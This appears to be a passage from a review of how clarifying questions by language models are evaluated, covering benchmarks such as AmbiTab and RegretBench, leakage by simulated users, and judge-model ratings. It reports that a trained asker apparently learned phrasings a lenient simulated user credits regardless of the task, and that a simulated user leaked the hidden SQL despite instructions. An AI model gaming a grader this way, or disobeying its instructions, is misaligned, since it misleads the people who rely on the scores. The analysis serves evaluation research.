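The size of the gap also depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. Apart from 49 unambiguous requests, AmbiTab-Bird contains only tasks that Qwen3-8B got wrong without the missing information and right with it. AmbiTab-EW-Bird includes a task if withholding the hints caused at least one of two models to fail, and one of those models was the solver. This is a sensible way to find tasks where questions matter, but the 60-point gap on AmbiTab-Bird therefore doesn't show how much clarification would help with ordinary requests.

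The condition with everything resolved is not a strict ceiling either. The script always uses the same wording, and another asker might get answers that are easier for the solver to use, so the share could in principle exceed 100%.

### Training on good questions or on success

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also trained the asker on 537 AmbiTab-Bird tasks. After each conversation, it received the F1 of its questions as a reward, so it had to cover the ambiguities without wasting questions. The solver played no part in the training. These are the results in percent, before and after:

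| Dataset | Success | Question precision | Ambiguity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | 59.5 → 71.9 | 31.0 → 37.0 | 67.7 → 83.4 |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | 69.0 → 72.2 | 33.6 → 38.0 | 69.8 → 79.3 |
| AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact | 9.7 → 9.7 | 32.1 → 36.4 | 57.7 → 65.1 |
| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | 35.0 → 37.3 | 24.0 → 27.3 | 71.7 → 81.8 |
| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | 56.3 → 59.4 | 19.5 → 21.7 | 58.3 → 65.0 |
| AmbiTab-TACO | 72.8 → 77.0 | 29.1 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 89.8 |
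| Mean | 50.4 → 54.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 | 68.4 → 77.4 |

(The starting figures for the first two datasets differ from those above because this comparison uses only their development tasks, 127 for AmbiTab-Bird and 446 for AmbiTab-EW-Bird.)

Precision and recall rose on all six datasets, and success rose on five. The largest gain in success, 12.4 points, is the least independent because the researchers used the same 127 tasks to monitor training. On the four datasets from other sources, gains in success ranged from 0 to 4.2 points. On AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact, recall rose by 7.4 points but success didn't change, which again shows why measuring success alone isn't enough.

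The asker also seems never to have learned when to stop. In AmbiTab-Ambrosia and AmbiTab-AmbiQT, every task has one ambiguity and the asker may ask up to three questions. If it always asks three, at most one can find something new, so precision will be a third of recall. The ratio is almost exactly that on both datasets, before and after training. On AmbiTab-Ambrosia, for example, recall is 81.8 and precision is 27.3. The trained asker raised the right point more often, but it apparently kept asking after it had the answer, even though the reward penalised the extra questions.

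The researchers also trained two askers with a reward of 1 if the final query was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Their mean success rates were 51.7% and 51.9%, compared with 54.6% for the asker trained on F1. A reward for success depends on the solver, which during this training was the small model. When the solver fails whatever the asker does, a good question and a useless one both get a reward of 0, so the asker can't learn to tell them apart.

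A failed training run on AmbiTab-BIRD-Interact fits this explanation. The asker made 16 attempts at each request, and for most requests all 16 earned the same reward. Its recall fell from 66.8% to 59.4% before the run crashed. However, each method had only one training run, and one of the askers trained on success had 16 updates instead of 40, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better in general.

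### Lucky guesses

A solver can produce the right result without learning what the user meant. AmbiTab-AmbiQT can be used to estimate how often this happens. It contains each ambiguous request twice, once for each of two readings that give different results, so a solver that never asks can be right on at most half of the tasks. The solver got 33.5% of the tasks right without asking.

Lucky guesses also raise the score when the model does ask. Suppose the solver succeeds 73.7% of the time when a question has found the ambiguity and 33.5% of the time when none has. The asker finds it in 58.3% of the tasks, so the expected success rate is

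0.583 × 73.7% + 0.417 × 33.5% = 43.0% + 14.0% = 57.0%

The measured rate is 56.3%, so the assumption seems about right. By this estimate, in roughly a quarter of the successes, the questions missed the ambiguity and the solver guessed correctly. Scoring each conversation's questions by its result would wrongly credit the questions in those cases.

If a benchmark includes only the most common reading of each request, a model that always assumes that reading will look as if it never needs to ask. Including every reading, as AmbiTab-AmbiQT does, limits this problem.

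### Failure after a good question

*Clarification Is Not Enough* argues that models have more trouble using an answer than deciding to ask for one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the collection of conversations about financial tables and texts that CIGAsk also used. In one example, a user asks for a company's net sales from "cream and other", and the right response is to ask which year.

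GPT-4o simulated the user and was given the dataset's own clarifying question. If the tested model's question meant the same thing, GPT-4o replied with the recorded answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant". GPT-4o also judged whether the final answer was correct.

| Model | Asked when the request was ambiguous, before training | The same, after training | Final answer correct when it asked | Final answer correct on clear requests |
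|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 68% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 71% | 18% | 36% |

(The last two columns are also from after training, and the final one covers the requests that the model rightly answered directly.)

Training nearly solved the models' failure to ask, but most of the conversations in which they asked still ended with a wrong answer. In a further test, the researchers gave a version of Llama reasoning from GPT-4o about whether to ask at each turn. It then asked on 96% of the ambiguous requests, but only 13% of those conversations ended with a correct answer.

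The paper concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests, because the 28% and 18% include every conversation in which the model asked anything. For example, if the model asked which product the user meant when the missing detail was the year, the simulated user replied "irrelevant", and the model had to answer without knowing the year. The paper mentions such wrong questions, but its figures don't separate them from failures to use a good reply.

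Accuracy on the clear requests allows a rough estimate of how often each model asked the right question. If a model does as well after receiving the right answer as it does on clear requests, and always fails after a wrong question, then about 75% of Llama's questions were right (28.4 / 38.0) and about 50% of Qwen's (18.0 / 35.7). On these assumptions, much of Qwen's trouble came from what it asked, and both models were also poor at answering questions about financial tables. The simulated user's replies already show which questions were right, so the researchers could find out more just by reporting the accuracy of the final answers separately for those questions.

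*When Search Agents Should Ask* reports figures of this kind for search tasks. When GPT-5.4 asked a question at an ambiguous step, it asked the right one 87.5% of the time, and it both asked the right one and solved the step 76.0% of the time. So it failed about 13% of the steps on which it had asked the right question. MiniMax-M2.7's rates were 78.6% and 60.7%, so it failed 23% of such steps. Claude Opus 4.7 failed only 4%. Failing after a good question is a real problem, but for most of these models it is much smaller than the PACIFIC figures would suggest.

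When a task fails, it is also hard to know whether an answer would have helped. *AM-Bench (2026)* estimates this by matching agents' runs on incomplete requests with runs that had full information. It finds that clarification would mostly help agents finish their tasks and would do little to stop them from breaking the user's constraints, though these are estimates. Evaluators can't see this difference if they combine both outcomes into one success rate.

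### Success after a poor question

A poor question can also end in success if the user's reply gives more information than the question asked for. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. It tests agents that shop online or save videos and places for someone wearing a camera. In 28 of the main tasks, the camera shows several things that the user might mean. In each, the agent's first question gets a prewritten reply that settles the ambiguity whatever the question was. Even an agent that asked "Is it sunny outside?" would learn which product the user wanted. Success on these tasks therefore can't show that a question was well aimed, and the paper says that the test measures whether agents seek clarification, not how well they word their questions.

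A less extreme problem is that useful questions can come with many useless ones. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the same untrained asker three prompts. In one, they simply told it to ask about unclear parts of the request. In the other two, they told it to list every possibly ambiguous term first. Those two prompts differed in how they presented the earlier questions and in when the asker should stop.

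| Prompt | Mean success | Question precision | Ambiguity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about unclear parts | 49.5% | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| List the terms, stop when there is nothing new to ask | 52.3% | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| List the terms, continue while any is unresolved | 52.2% | 28.7% | 69.9% |

The two prompts with lists are practically tied on success and recall, but one has half the precision of the other. With the less precise prompt, a user would have to answer many more questions for the same result. An evaluation that reports only success would not show this difference.

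Task success also doesn't always show how much of a request the model resolved, so *CLEAT (2026)* reports the coverage of its agent's questions separately. On one benchmark, the agent recovered 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On the two parts of AskBench, it resolved every required point in only 35% and 51% of the tasks.

### Regret

The success rate doesn't include the user's time, so a model can raise it by asking about everything. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RegretBench, a benchmark that scores the whole conversation.

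Each task has an ambiguous request, a list of possible intents, and the features that distinguish them. One request is "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" There are several forts with that name, so a good question would ask about the country. The researchers removed requests with one dominant reading, such as a question about what Neymar is known for. The model may ask up to five questions in its own words. A program matches each one to a distinguishing feature, or marks it as unsupported if it doesn't match any, and a simulated user replies. The conversation then receives a reward:

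reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the intended reading and 0 if it doesn't. The length penalty is a fixed weight times the number of tokens the model writes. Further penalties apply when the model asks an unsupported question, asks again after the intent is clear, or fails to commit to an answer within the limit. The model is also penalized when the user's reply is unsure, off-topic or contradictory, which may not be the model's fault.

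Regret is the reward of a reference planner, which stands in for the best policy, minus the reward of the evaluated model. The planner has the benchmark's list of intents and chooses from the supported questions, under the same costs and turn limit as the model. The model must generate the possible readings and the questions itself. Ta and colleagues claim only that the planner is a strong questioner within the benchmark's own description of each task, not that it is the best possible one.

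A regret of 0.2 is more serious when asking could have gained only 0.2 than when it could have gained 0.8. The researchers therefore also divide the regret on each task by the planner's lead over the best immediate answer. Suppose the planner earns 0.95, the best immediate answer earns 0.40, and the model earns 0.73. The model's regret is 0.22, and its normalised regret is 0.22 / 0.55, or 0.40. A value of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, 1 means that it did only as well as the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 means that it did worse. Subtracting normalised regret from 1 gives the share of the gap closed, here 60%, but with costs and penalties included.

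Ta and colleagues tested 13 models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on general-knowledge questions with a cooperative simulated user. These five results show the range:

| Model | Success | Questions | Cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
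| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

(The published numbers for K2-Think don't quite add up, but the difference is only 0.08.)

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the intended reading equally often. But Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and incurred over six times as much in penalties, so its conversations did barely better than answering immediately. GPT-4.1, an old model without a reasoning mode, did almost as well as Gemini. Even Gemini achieved less than half of the planner's improvement over answering immediately.

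K2-Think's reward depends more on how much it wrote than on how many questions it asked. It asked about 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but its token penalty was 40 times as high, so most of the difference must come from the length of its turns. Tokens are also a doubtful measure of the burden on a user, because a short question like "What was your taxable income in 2019?" could take an hour to answer.

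Without normalisation, regret adds little information beyond the reward in these results. The planner earns close to 1 on average, so regret is almost exactly 1 minus the reward and ranks the models in nearly the same order. GPT-4.1's regret of 0.34 consists of about 0.21 for wrong readings, 0.11 for the text it wrote and 0.02 for penalties. This breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows that GPT-4.1 would gain more from asking better questions or making better use of the answers than from writing less.

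The models' ranking also depends on the weight of the token penalty. Gemini leads GPT-4.1 by 0.0002. If the penalty per token were twice as large, Gemini would fall to third, behind GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The researchers accept that other uses need other weights, and that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

Asking was less worthwhile in a smaller test, where models helped users choose a product. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, so it did about as well as an immediate answer would have. Qwen 3.5 Flash did slightly worse, at 1.07, and Grok 4.1 Fast did much worse, at 2.01.

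The researchers also tried to improve two models by adding guidance to the prompt. One version of the guidance was a single example of a good conversation, in which the assistant asks which city the user means and then answers. The other contained instructions on when to ask and when to answer, with short examples of good and bad behaviour.

| Model | Guidance | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
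| Qwen 3.5 Flash | None | 71.1% | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | One example | 69.3% | 0.571 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Explanation | 71.5% | 0.586 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 77.5% | 0.565 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | One example | 77.0% | 0.568 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Explanation | 77.6% | 0.575 |

The explanation helped both models a little. The single example made Qwen's conversations shorter, which raised its reward slightly even though its success fell. The largest gain in reward was 0.02, and Ta and colleagues give no margins of error, though they write that such prompts can fundamentally change how a model clarifies. They also report that the example cut Maverick's questions from 1.6 to 1.1 per conversation. This drop probably comes from a copying error, because Maverick's published numbers for questions, cost and penalties are identical to those of Qwen without guidance, and they don't add up to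 Maverick's reward.

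## How simulated users distort the score

Most evaluations of clarifying questions use a simulated user because people are slow and expensive. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues tested an assistant with 76 people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), and each of the 456 tasks took a median of about seven minutes. Ghoroghchian and colleagues ran 141,024 conversations just to check their simulated users for leakage, which would have taken people more than 16,000 hours at seven minutes each. Training an assistant also takes many conversations. A program can also keep the user's hidden intent and patience the same for every model.

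The score depends partly on the program that simulates the user. If the program reveals too much, poor questions look useful, and wrong replies make good questions look useless.

### How a simulated user leaks

Each time the model asks a question, a simulated user must decide which ambiguity, if any, the question addresses, and must word a reply. AmbiTab, the benchmark of ambiguous database requests, uses a matcher for the first task and a responder for the second. In other evaluations, one language model often does both in a single step.

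Errors in either matching or responding can inflate the model's score. In the running example, a user asks for a list of the top earners. If the model replies "Could you clarify?", a lenient matcher may decide that this addresses the meaning of "earnings", and the responder then says whether bonuses count. If the model instead asks a good question about earnings, the responder may answer "Salary plus bonus, and I need ten names", which also gives the length of the list, though the model never asked about it.

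These two leaks distort different scores. If the solver makes no mistakes of its own and the probabilities are the same as before, its best guess without any information is right 45% of the time.

| Conversation | Recall recorded | Recall deserved | Success measured | Success deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matcher credits "Could you clarify?" with the point on earnings | 50% | 0% | 50% | 45% |
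| The reply about earnings also gives the length | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Undeserved credit mainly raises recall here, because the answer about earnings usually matches what the solver would have assumed without it. The extra detail in the second conversation doubles the success rate but does not change recall.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues define both kinds of leakage by comparison with a perfect user:

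- leakage in success = success with the simulated user − success with a perfect user
- leakage in recall = recall with the simulated user's matcher and perfect replies − recall with a perfect user

In the second definition, the replies are perfect, so only the matcher can cause a difference. Either number can be negative if the simulated user is less helpful than it should be.

How much leakage a test finds depends on how it defines a perfect user. In theory the definition could be based on a real population of users, but in AmbiTab's tests the perfect user reveals no missing details in reply to a vague question. A patient person might well answer "Could you clarify?" with both missing details, so some of what AmbiTab counts as leakage would be ordinary helpfulness in a real conversation. The strict convention still makes sense for scoring questions, because it stops a model from getting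 credit for details that the user volunteers.

### AmbiTab's tests for leakage

Nobody has a perfect user to compare with, so Ghoroghchian and colleagues use the simple program that matches words and returns stored replies. They compare it with two language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, in the role of the user. Two of their tests check the matcher:

- The asker sees an unrelated request, about a different database, while the matcher still works with the original task. The asker's questions should earn almost no credit, because they are about something else.
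- A script alternates between "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." It should earn no credit at all.

Two more check the responder:

- The asker and the matcher stay the same, but stored replies take the place of the responder's own. If success falls, the responder was giving away more than the stored replies do.
- A script asks about every ambiguity and adds a plea for as much detail as possible, including the exact SQL. Success should be no higher than when the same script talks to the program with stored replies.

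None of these tests needs a judge model, which could itself be wrong. The test with the unrelated request gives the clearest results. The table shows the recall that the asker's misdirected questions earned, in percent:

| Dataset | Stored replies | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiTab-Bird | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| AmbiTab-EW-Bird | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| AmbiTab-Ambrosia | 0.5 | 7.2 | 53.3 |
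| AmbiTab-AmbiQT | 13.1 | 9.9 | 70.9 |
| AmbiTab-TACO | 1.0 | 0.7 | 49.5 |

On AmbiTab-AmbiQT, Gemma gave an asker that hadn't seen the request credit for about seven in ten ambiguities. When the same asker had the right request, its recall with Gemma was 93.0%, so it would have got most of that credit whatever the task. Some credit is to be expected, perhaps because a question about one database can happen to fit another, but the figure with stored replies was only 13.1%. Qwen gave less than that.

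Almost every task in the last three datasets has a single ambiguity, so a matcher biased toward finding a match has only one to choose. This may partly explain Gemma's high figures. But the simulated users also had access to different information on the first two datasets, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the number of ambiguities.

A simulated user can reject questions about the wrong request and still accept vague ones. On AmbiTab-Bird, Gemma rejected nearly all the questions about the wrong request, but the script with two stock phrases still reached a recall of 74.1% with Gemma as the simulated user, compared with 7.8% with Qwen. Gemma often treated a vague question as if it asked about everything. On AmbiTab-EW-Bird, the script's recall was 61.0% with Gemma and 0.8% with Qwen.

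### Does leakage explain the higher success?

Gemma's leniency coincided with better results. On AmbiTab-AmbiQT, replacing Qwen with Gemma as the simulated user raised success from 57.7% to 69.3%, with the same asker and solver. The solver got 33.5% right without questions and about 74% with all ambiguities resolved, so the asker seems to close 59% of that gap with Qwen as the user and 91% with Gemma.

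Ghoroghchian and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate leakage as the cause. Gemma and Qwen also differ in how they word replies, and a different reply can lead to a different next question.

The method used earlier to estimate lucky guesses on this dataset gives a rough check of how the gain came about. With Gemma's recall of 93.0%, it predicts

0.930 × 73.0% + 0.070 × 33.5% = 70.2%

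and the measured rate was 69.3%. The same calculation for Qwen predicts 58.4%, and the measured rate was 57.7%. The rise in success is therefore about what one would expect from the rise in credited questions. When Gemma gave credit, the solver apparently got the information that went with it, whether or not the question had earned it.

We don't know how much of the extra credit was undeserved, since Gemma may also have accepted reasonable questions that Qwen rejected. The test with the unrelated request can't settle this, because it measures leakage for an asker that has seen the wrong request, and an asker that has seen the right one will ask different questions. Ghoroghchian and colleagues prove a loose limit on how much leakage can differ between the two askers. Even if nine in ten of an asker's questions didn't depend on the request, the limit would allow a difference of up to 54 percentage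 points over three questions.

### When the simulated user can read the solution

Many simulated users have access to the correct solution so they can answer questions nobody anticipated. In AmbiTab, the solution is an SQL query. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested the responder with and without that query in its instructions, and kept the matcher unchanged.

The instructions told the model simulating the user not to reveal any part of the correct SQL and promised it a $10,000 bonus for following the rules, but it leaked anyway. When it could see the query, the script that pleaded for detail succeeded more often, by up to 10.4 points, and the gain was clear on three of the five datasets for both Qwen and Gemma. The ordinary asker never asked for SQL, yet its success also rose by up to 7.1 points, and the increase was statistically clear in six of the ten combinations of dataset and model.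 AmbiTab-TACO, the smallest dataset, was the only one with no detectable effect.

Removing the query doesn't close the channel completely, because the notes on each ambiguity can contain pieces of it.

Training can make leakage worse. Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained an asker on the F1 of its questions, using only the program with stored replies as its user. When they then tested it on AmbiTab-AmbiQT with Gemma as the user and an unrelated request, its recall was 82.0%, up from 70.9% before training. With stored replies, recall rose only from 13.1% to 16.8%. The asker seems to have learned phrasings that Gemma credits regardless of the task. An asker trained with Gemma as its user would probably learn more of them.

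### Replies that tell the model too little

A language model playing the user can also fail to pass on information that a stored reply would include. On AmbiTab-EW-Bird, a script asked about every ambiguity in the same words each time. Excluding tasks that were too long for the two models, the solver succeeded on 81.4% of tasks with stored replies, 78.9% with Qwen's and 75.0% with Gemma's. Gemma credited questions most readily but gave the least useful replies, so a single simulated user can inflate recall and lower the success rate at the same time.

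A weak model simulating the user can give answers that don't match what the user meant. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* replaced GPT-4o, which had played the user for CIGAsk, with two small open models. Each received the same description of the user's intent.

| Simulated user | F1 of all answers | F1 of answers after a question | Asked when the request was ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% |
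| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46% |

The researchers read the replies in eight ambiguous cases. The 7B model's reply matched the user's intent in all eight, and the 3B model's in only one. In one case, the assistant's question was "Which expense?" The user meant selling and administrative expenses, but the 3B model's reply was "Research and development".

CIGAsk's reward can penalize a well-aimed question when the reply to it is wrong. That would explain why the assistant trained with the 3B model asked about half as often. The results don't show how much of the drop in F1 came from poor training and how much, if any, came from wrong replies during the test.

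The close match between GPT-4o and the 7B model suggests that the cheaper 7B model can replace GPT-4o as the simulated user, but it is weak evidence that either behaves like a person. Both followed the same instructions and may differ from people in the same way.

### Simulated users and real people

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant with a simulated user and then tested it with people. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The simulated user had the full description and was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

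Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained assistant got only 13.6%, so the improvement did come from the conversation.

Some of it may have come from replies that contained more than one hidden detail. When the number of questions was fixed, the trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained one's, and the replies were 7 to 10 words longer. The results with an impatient simulated user also suggest this. That user stops at a random point and answers about two thirds of the questions on average, yet the assistant recovered 69.1% of the details. If each reply contained at most one hidden detail, more than nine in ten of the answered questions would have had to reveal a new one, even after allowing for lucky guesses. With a patient user, who answered every question, the rate was at most about eight in ten. The difference may arise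 partly because the first few questions are the easiest to aim, but replies with several details also seem likely to be part of the explanation.

Such replies aren't always leakage. If the assistant asks about both the color and the position of a car, a reply with both details only answers what was asked, and the mistake is counting the request as one question. Real people's replies to the trained assistant were also longer, by about 17 words on average, so the simulated user's longer replies were at least partly a natural response to longer questions.

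Training also improved the assistant's results with people, but by less than with simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues used embedding similarity to measure how much closer the conversation brought the description and the image to the original. Depending on the comparison, training added 0.04 to 0.20 to the similarity gain with simulated users and 0.01 to 0.03 with people. But the tasks differed, since people wrote their own requests and usually answered only a few questions, so the gap can't all be attributed to the simulated users.

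People also stopped answering for different reasons than the simulated user did. When the assistant could choose how much to ask, training made it ask the simulated user more questions. In the test with people, the assistant kept asking until they stopped, and they answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The stopping point of their impatient simulated user doesn't depend on what it has already told the assistant.

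*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) measures the bias of simulated users in a related setting, search queries, not in replies to clarifying questions. It compares messages that language models wrote in the role of a search user with messages from real users in a public collection of search conversations. By default, the simulated messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for the real ones.

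The model's longer, more explicit queries made the search system look better than it was. In cases where real users' queries found little, the model's queries raised the nDCG score by 0.136. nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the list. The model's queries also found a relevant passage in 57% of the cases where real users' queries had found none. Telling the model to be terse reduced the overestimate only to 0.087. When Zerhoudi and colleagues instead trained a small model on real messages, the overestimate was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

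They also trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no prompt lowered the classifier's score below 0.85, while training the simulator lowered it to 0.45. Matching the length of real messages was evidently not enough to make simulated ones pass as real.

If the same holds for clarifying questions, simulated users will tend to make them look more useful than they are. A real user who wants ten names may just type "ten", or answer a different question from the one the model asked. If the bias is largest where real users struggle, as it was for search, it also won't cancel out when two models are compared, because the model that handles unclear replies worse will gain more from clear ones.

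### What the safeguards cost

Fixed replies are the strictest way to keep a simulated user from giving extra information. AmbiTab's program and HiL-Bench's tool both use them, so neither can adapt its reply to the question's wording. AmbiTab's program searches for particular terms and returns a refusal when it can't match a question to one of two ambiguities, so it may reject a sensible question that a person would understand. If a language model matches questions to the fixed replies, a question can still receive undeserved credit.

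A more flexible approach is to let a language model write the replies but limit them to what the assistant asked. CIGAsk's simulated user must address only one point, use fewer than 20 words, and respond to a vague question by asking the assistant to be specific. It also must not mention any values from the data, which keeps it from giving away the answer to a question about a company's accounts. These rules make the user more guarded than most people would be. Someone who forgot to mention the length of a list will often add it when the assistant's question reminds them. The rules also work only if the model playing the user follows them, and AmbiTab's experiment with the SQL query shows that it may not.

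Simulated users can also say that they don't know. Both language models in AmbiTab may call a question unanswerable, and Pranav M R and colleagues told theirs to give only replies that the full description clearly supported. This prevents invented details, which would send the solver in a direction the user never chose. But people can usually decide about something they hadn't considered. A real user who was asked whether the list of top earners should include former employees would think for a moment and say no. If a simulated user says "I don't know" instead, the question looks wasted. Giving the simulated user more background about the user's situation would help, but it could then leak more information.

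Audits don't make the simulated user less realistic, but they are often too small to show much. A simulated user that gets three replies in ten wrong would still pass an eight-case check like the one for CIGAsk about 6% of the time. Pranav M R and colleagues used a judge model to check whether each reply stated about one hidden detail, and only when the assistant had asked for it. A judge model can check far more replies than a person can, but someone has to check its accuracy. Both kinds of audit compare replies with the recorded intent, so they can't show whether a real user would have said the same thing. To find that out, an evaluator needs conversations with people, even if only a few.

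AmbiTab's script of two stock phrases is a much easier check for any evaluator to add. If "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." get 74% recall from a simulated user, a model that gets 80% from the same user has shown very little skill at asking questions.

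## Ratings by people and by judge models

An evaluator can show a person the request and the model's question and ask how good the question is. A language model can do the rating instead for much less money. This method needs no reference lists, interpretations or simulated users, so it also works for requests that no benchmark has annotated. But the scores depend heavily on what the evaluator asks the raters and how much the raters know about the user.

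### Four criteria

Majumder and colleagues, who scored questions about Amazon products and Ubuntu problems by word overlap, also had people judge them. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered yes or no on three criteria:

- fluency: "Is the question grammatically well-formed i.e. a fluent English sentence?"
- relevance: "Is the question relevant to the context?"
- missing information: "Does the question ask for new information currently not included in the context?"

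For the fourth criterion, usefulness, the workers compared questions from two systems and chose the one that was "more useful to a potential buyer of the product" or, for the Ubuntu chats, to the other person in the conversation.

A well-phrased but pointless question can pass all three yes/no criteria. Here is how a reasonable rater might judge some questions about the request "list the top earners":

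| Question | Fluent | Relevant | Asks for missing information | Well targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want five people or ten? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you want the highest earners or the lowest? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Which font should the list use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Raters use the missing-information criterion to judge whether a point is still open, as far as they can see. Only the usefulness criterion covers whether that point affects the result.

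An irrelevant question can more easily score well for missing information, because nobody has mentioned its subject. On the Ubuntu chats, one system's questions averaged 0.74 out of 1 for relevance and 0.99 for missing information. So in at least a quarter of the judgments, the worker must have found the question irrelevant but still credited it with asking something new.

The yes/no criteria also separated the systems poorly on the Amazon data, where every system scored at least 0.90 for relevance. The comparisons showed larger differences, with workers preferring the best system's question to an older system's 77% of the time.

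### How far raters agree

Majumder and colleagues measured agreement among workers on the Amazon data with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.41 for fluency, 0.23 for missing information, 0.18 for relevance and 0.09 for usefulness, the criterion that matters most for targeting. Even when the two systems were very different, alpha for usefulness was only 0.16.

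The averages can still rank systems. Suppose each worker prefers the better system's question 77% of the time, whatever the product. Two workers would then make the same choice for 65% of the products, but only because they share an overall preference. Knowing one worker's choice for a given product would not help predict the other's. With hundreds of products, the overall preference is clear, but the result for any single question is mostly noise. By the standard formula for averaging raters (Spearman–Brown), each comparison would need roughly 22 people instead of three to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common target.

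Rao and Daumé's experts, who judged questions about technical problems, also agreed much more on which questions were valid than on which was best. People seem able to recognise a sensible question but find it harder to say which of several would help most.

Raters may also favor longer questions. In the Amazon data, questions that people marked as useful averaged 10.8 words, and the others averaged 8.2. The best system wrote 12.3 words per question, about twice as many as the systems it was built on. A longer question can be more specific, so the preference may be reasonable, but these figures can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

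### The 2024 study of usefulness

Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, looked for features that make people rate a clarifying question as useful. They used two collections from the search engine Bing, MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo, in which people had labelled questions good, fair or bad. Bing shows each question with two to five answers to choose from.

Rahmani and colleagues also presented 50 sampled items to seven experts, who judged the questions and marked which features were essential. The experts rated naturalness and relevance highly, but coverage (roughly, how many of the query's missing aspects a question addresses) was among the lowest-rated features. The researchers link this to a preference for specific questions over general ones.

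This result doesn't necessarily count against ambiguity recall, which rewards a model for covering everything that is unclear. The experts judged single questions, and a single question can cover five aspects only by being very broad or very long. A conversation can cover them with five specific questions, so someone could want low coverage from each question and still want high coverage from the whole conversation.

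The other evidence for specific questions is mixed. The researchers compared common templates and concluded that questions asking for details did better than those asking the user to rephrase a need. But "Who are you shopping for?", which asks for a particular detail, was good in 57% of cases on MIMICS, while "What would you like to know about …?", which names only the topic, was good in 94% of cases on MIMICS and 75% on MIMICS-Duo. "What are you trying to do?" was never good on MIMICS and always good on MIMICS-Duo.

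The answers shown with each question may explain some of this. On MIMICS-Duo, the share of good ratings rose from 65% with two possible answers to 85% with five. For example, buttons for prices, sizes and repairs make "What would you like to know about monitors?" a much more specific question.

The researchers also found that usefulness rose with the share of the question's words that matched the query, and fell with the share of the query's words that matched the question. They interpreted the second result as a sign that general questions are less useful, but word overlap is a very rough measure of how many aspects a question covers.

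In the same study, GPT-4 was poor at predicting people's labels. Its F1 was 0.27 on MIMICS and 0.30 on MIMICS-Duo, and adding features such as the question's length raised both only to 0.33. BERT, a much smaller model, reached 0.93 on MIMICS after training on the labels. That may overstate its skill, because MIMICS has only 252 different questions for 2,832 pairs of query and question. If the same questions appeared in both the training and test data, BERT could have learned which ones people liked. GPT-4 is old now, but the result shows why an evaluator should compare a judge model's ratings with people's before trusting them.

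### Judge models that know the right question or the true intent

A judge model can be given information that an ordinary rater lacks. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave their judge, GPT-4.1, a reference question to compare with each tested model's question. GPT-4.1 scored the questions from 0 to 5 on a sample of 30 cases from each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. The full benchmark has 1,020 ambiguous requests, expanded into 6,120 conversations.

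According to the paper, a 5 means that the question is fully appropriate for resolving the ambiguity. But the judge's instructions define the score as how well the response matches a "golden" one, and limit credit to what the golden response contains.

For the request "Tell me how to reach London", the benchmark's example of a clarifying question asks where the journey starts. If a model asked whether the user meant London in England or London in Ontario, a judge that followed the instructions would have to give a low score, even though the answer could keep the user from travelling to the wrong city. Like word overlap, this method penalizes useful questions that ask for different information than the example does, but it accepts different wording.

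Language models wrote about 95% of the benchmark's data, so the standard for a good question usually comes from another model. Under the instructions, a model also gets a 0 if it answers when it should ask. If the scores include such cases, they combine the quality of the questions with whether the model asks when it should.

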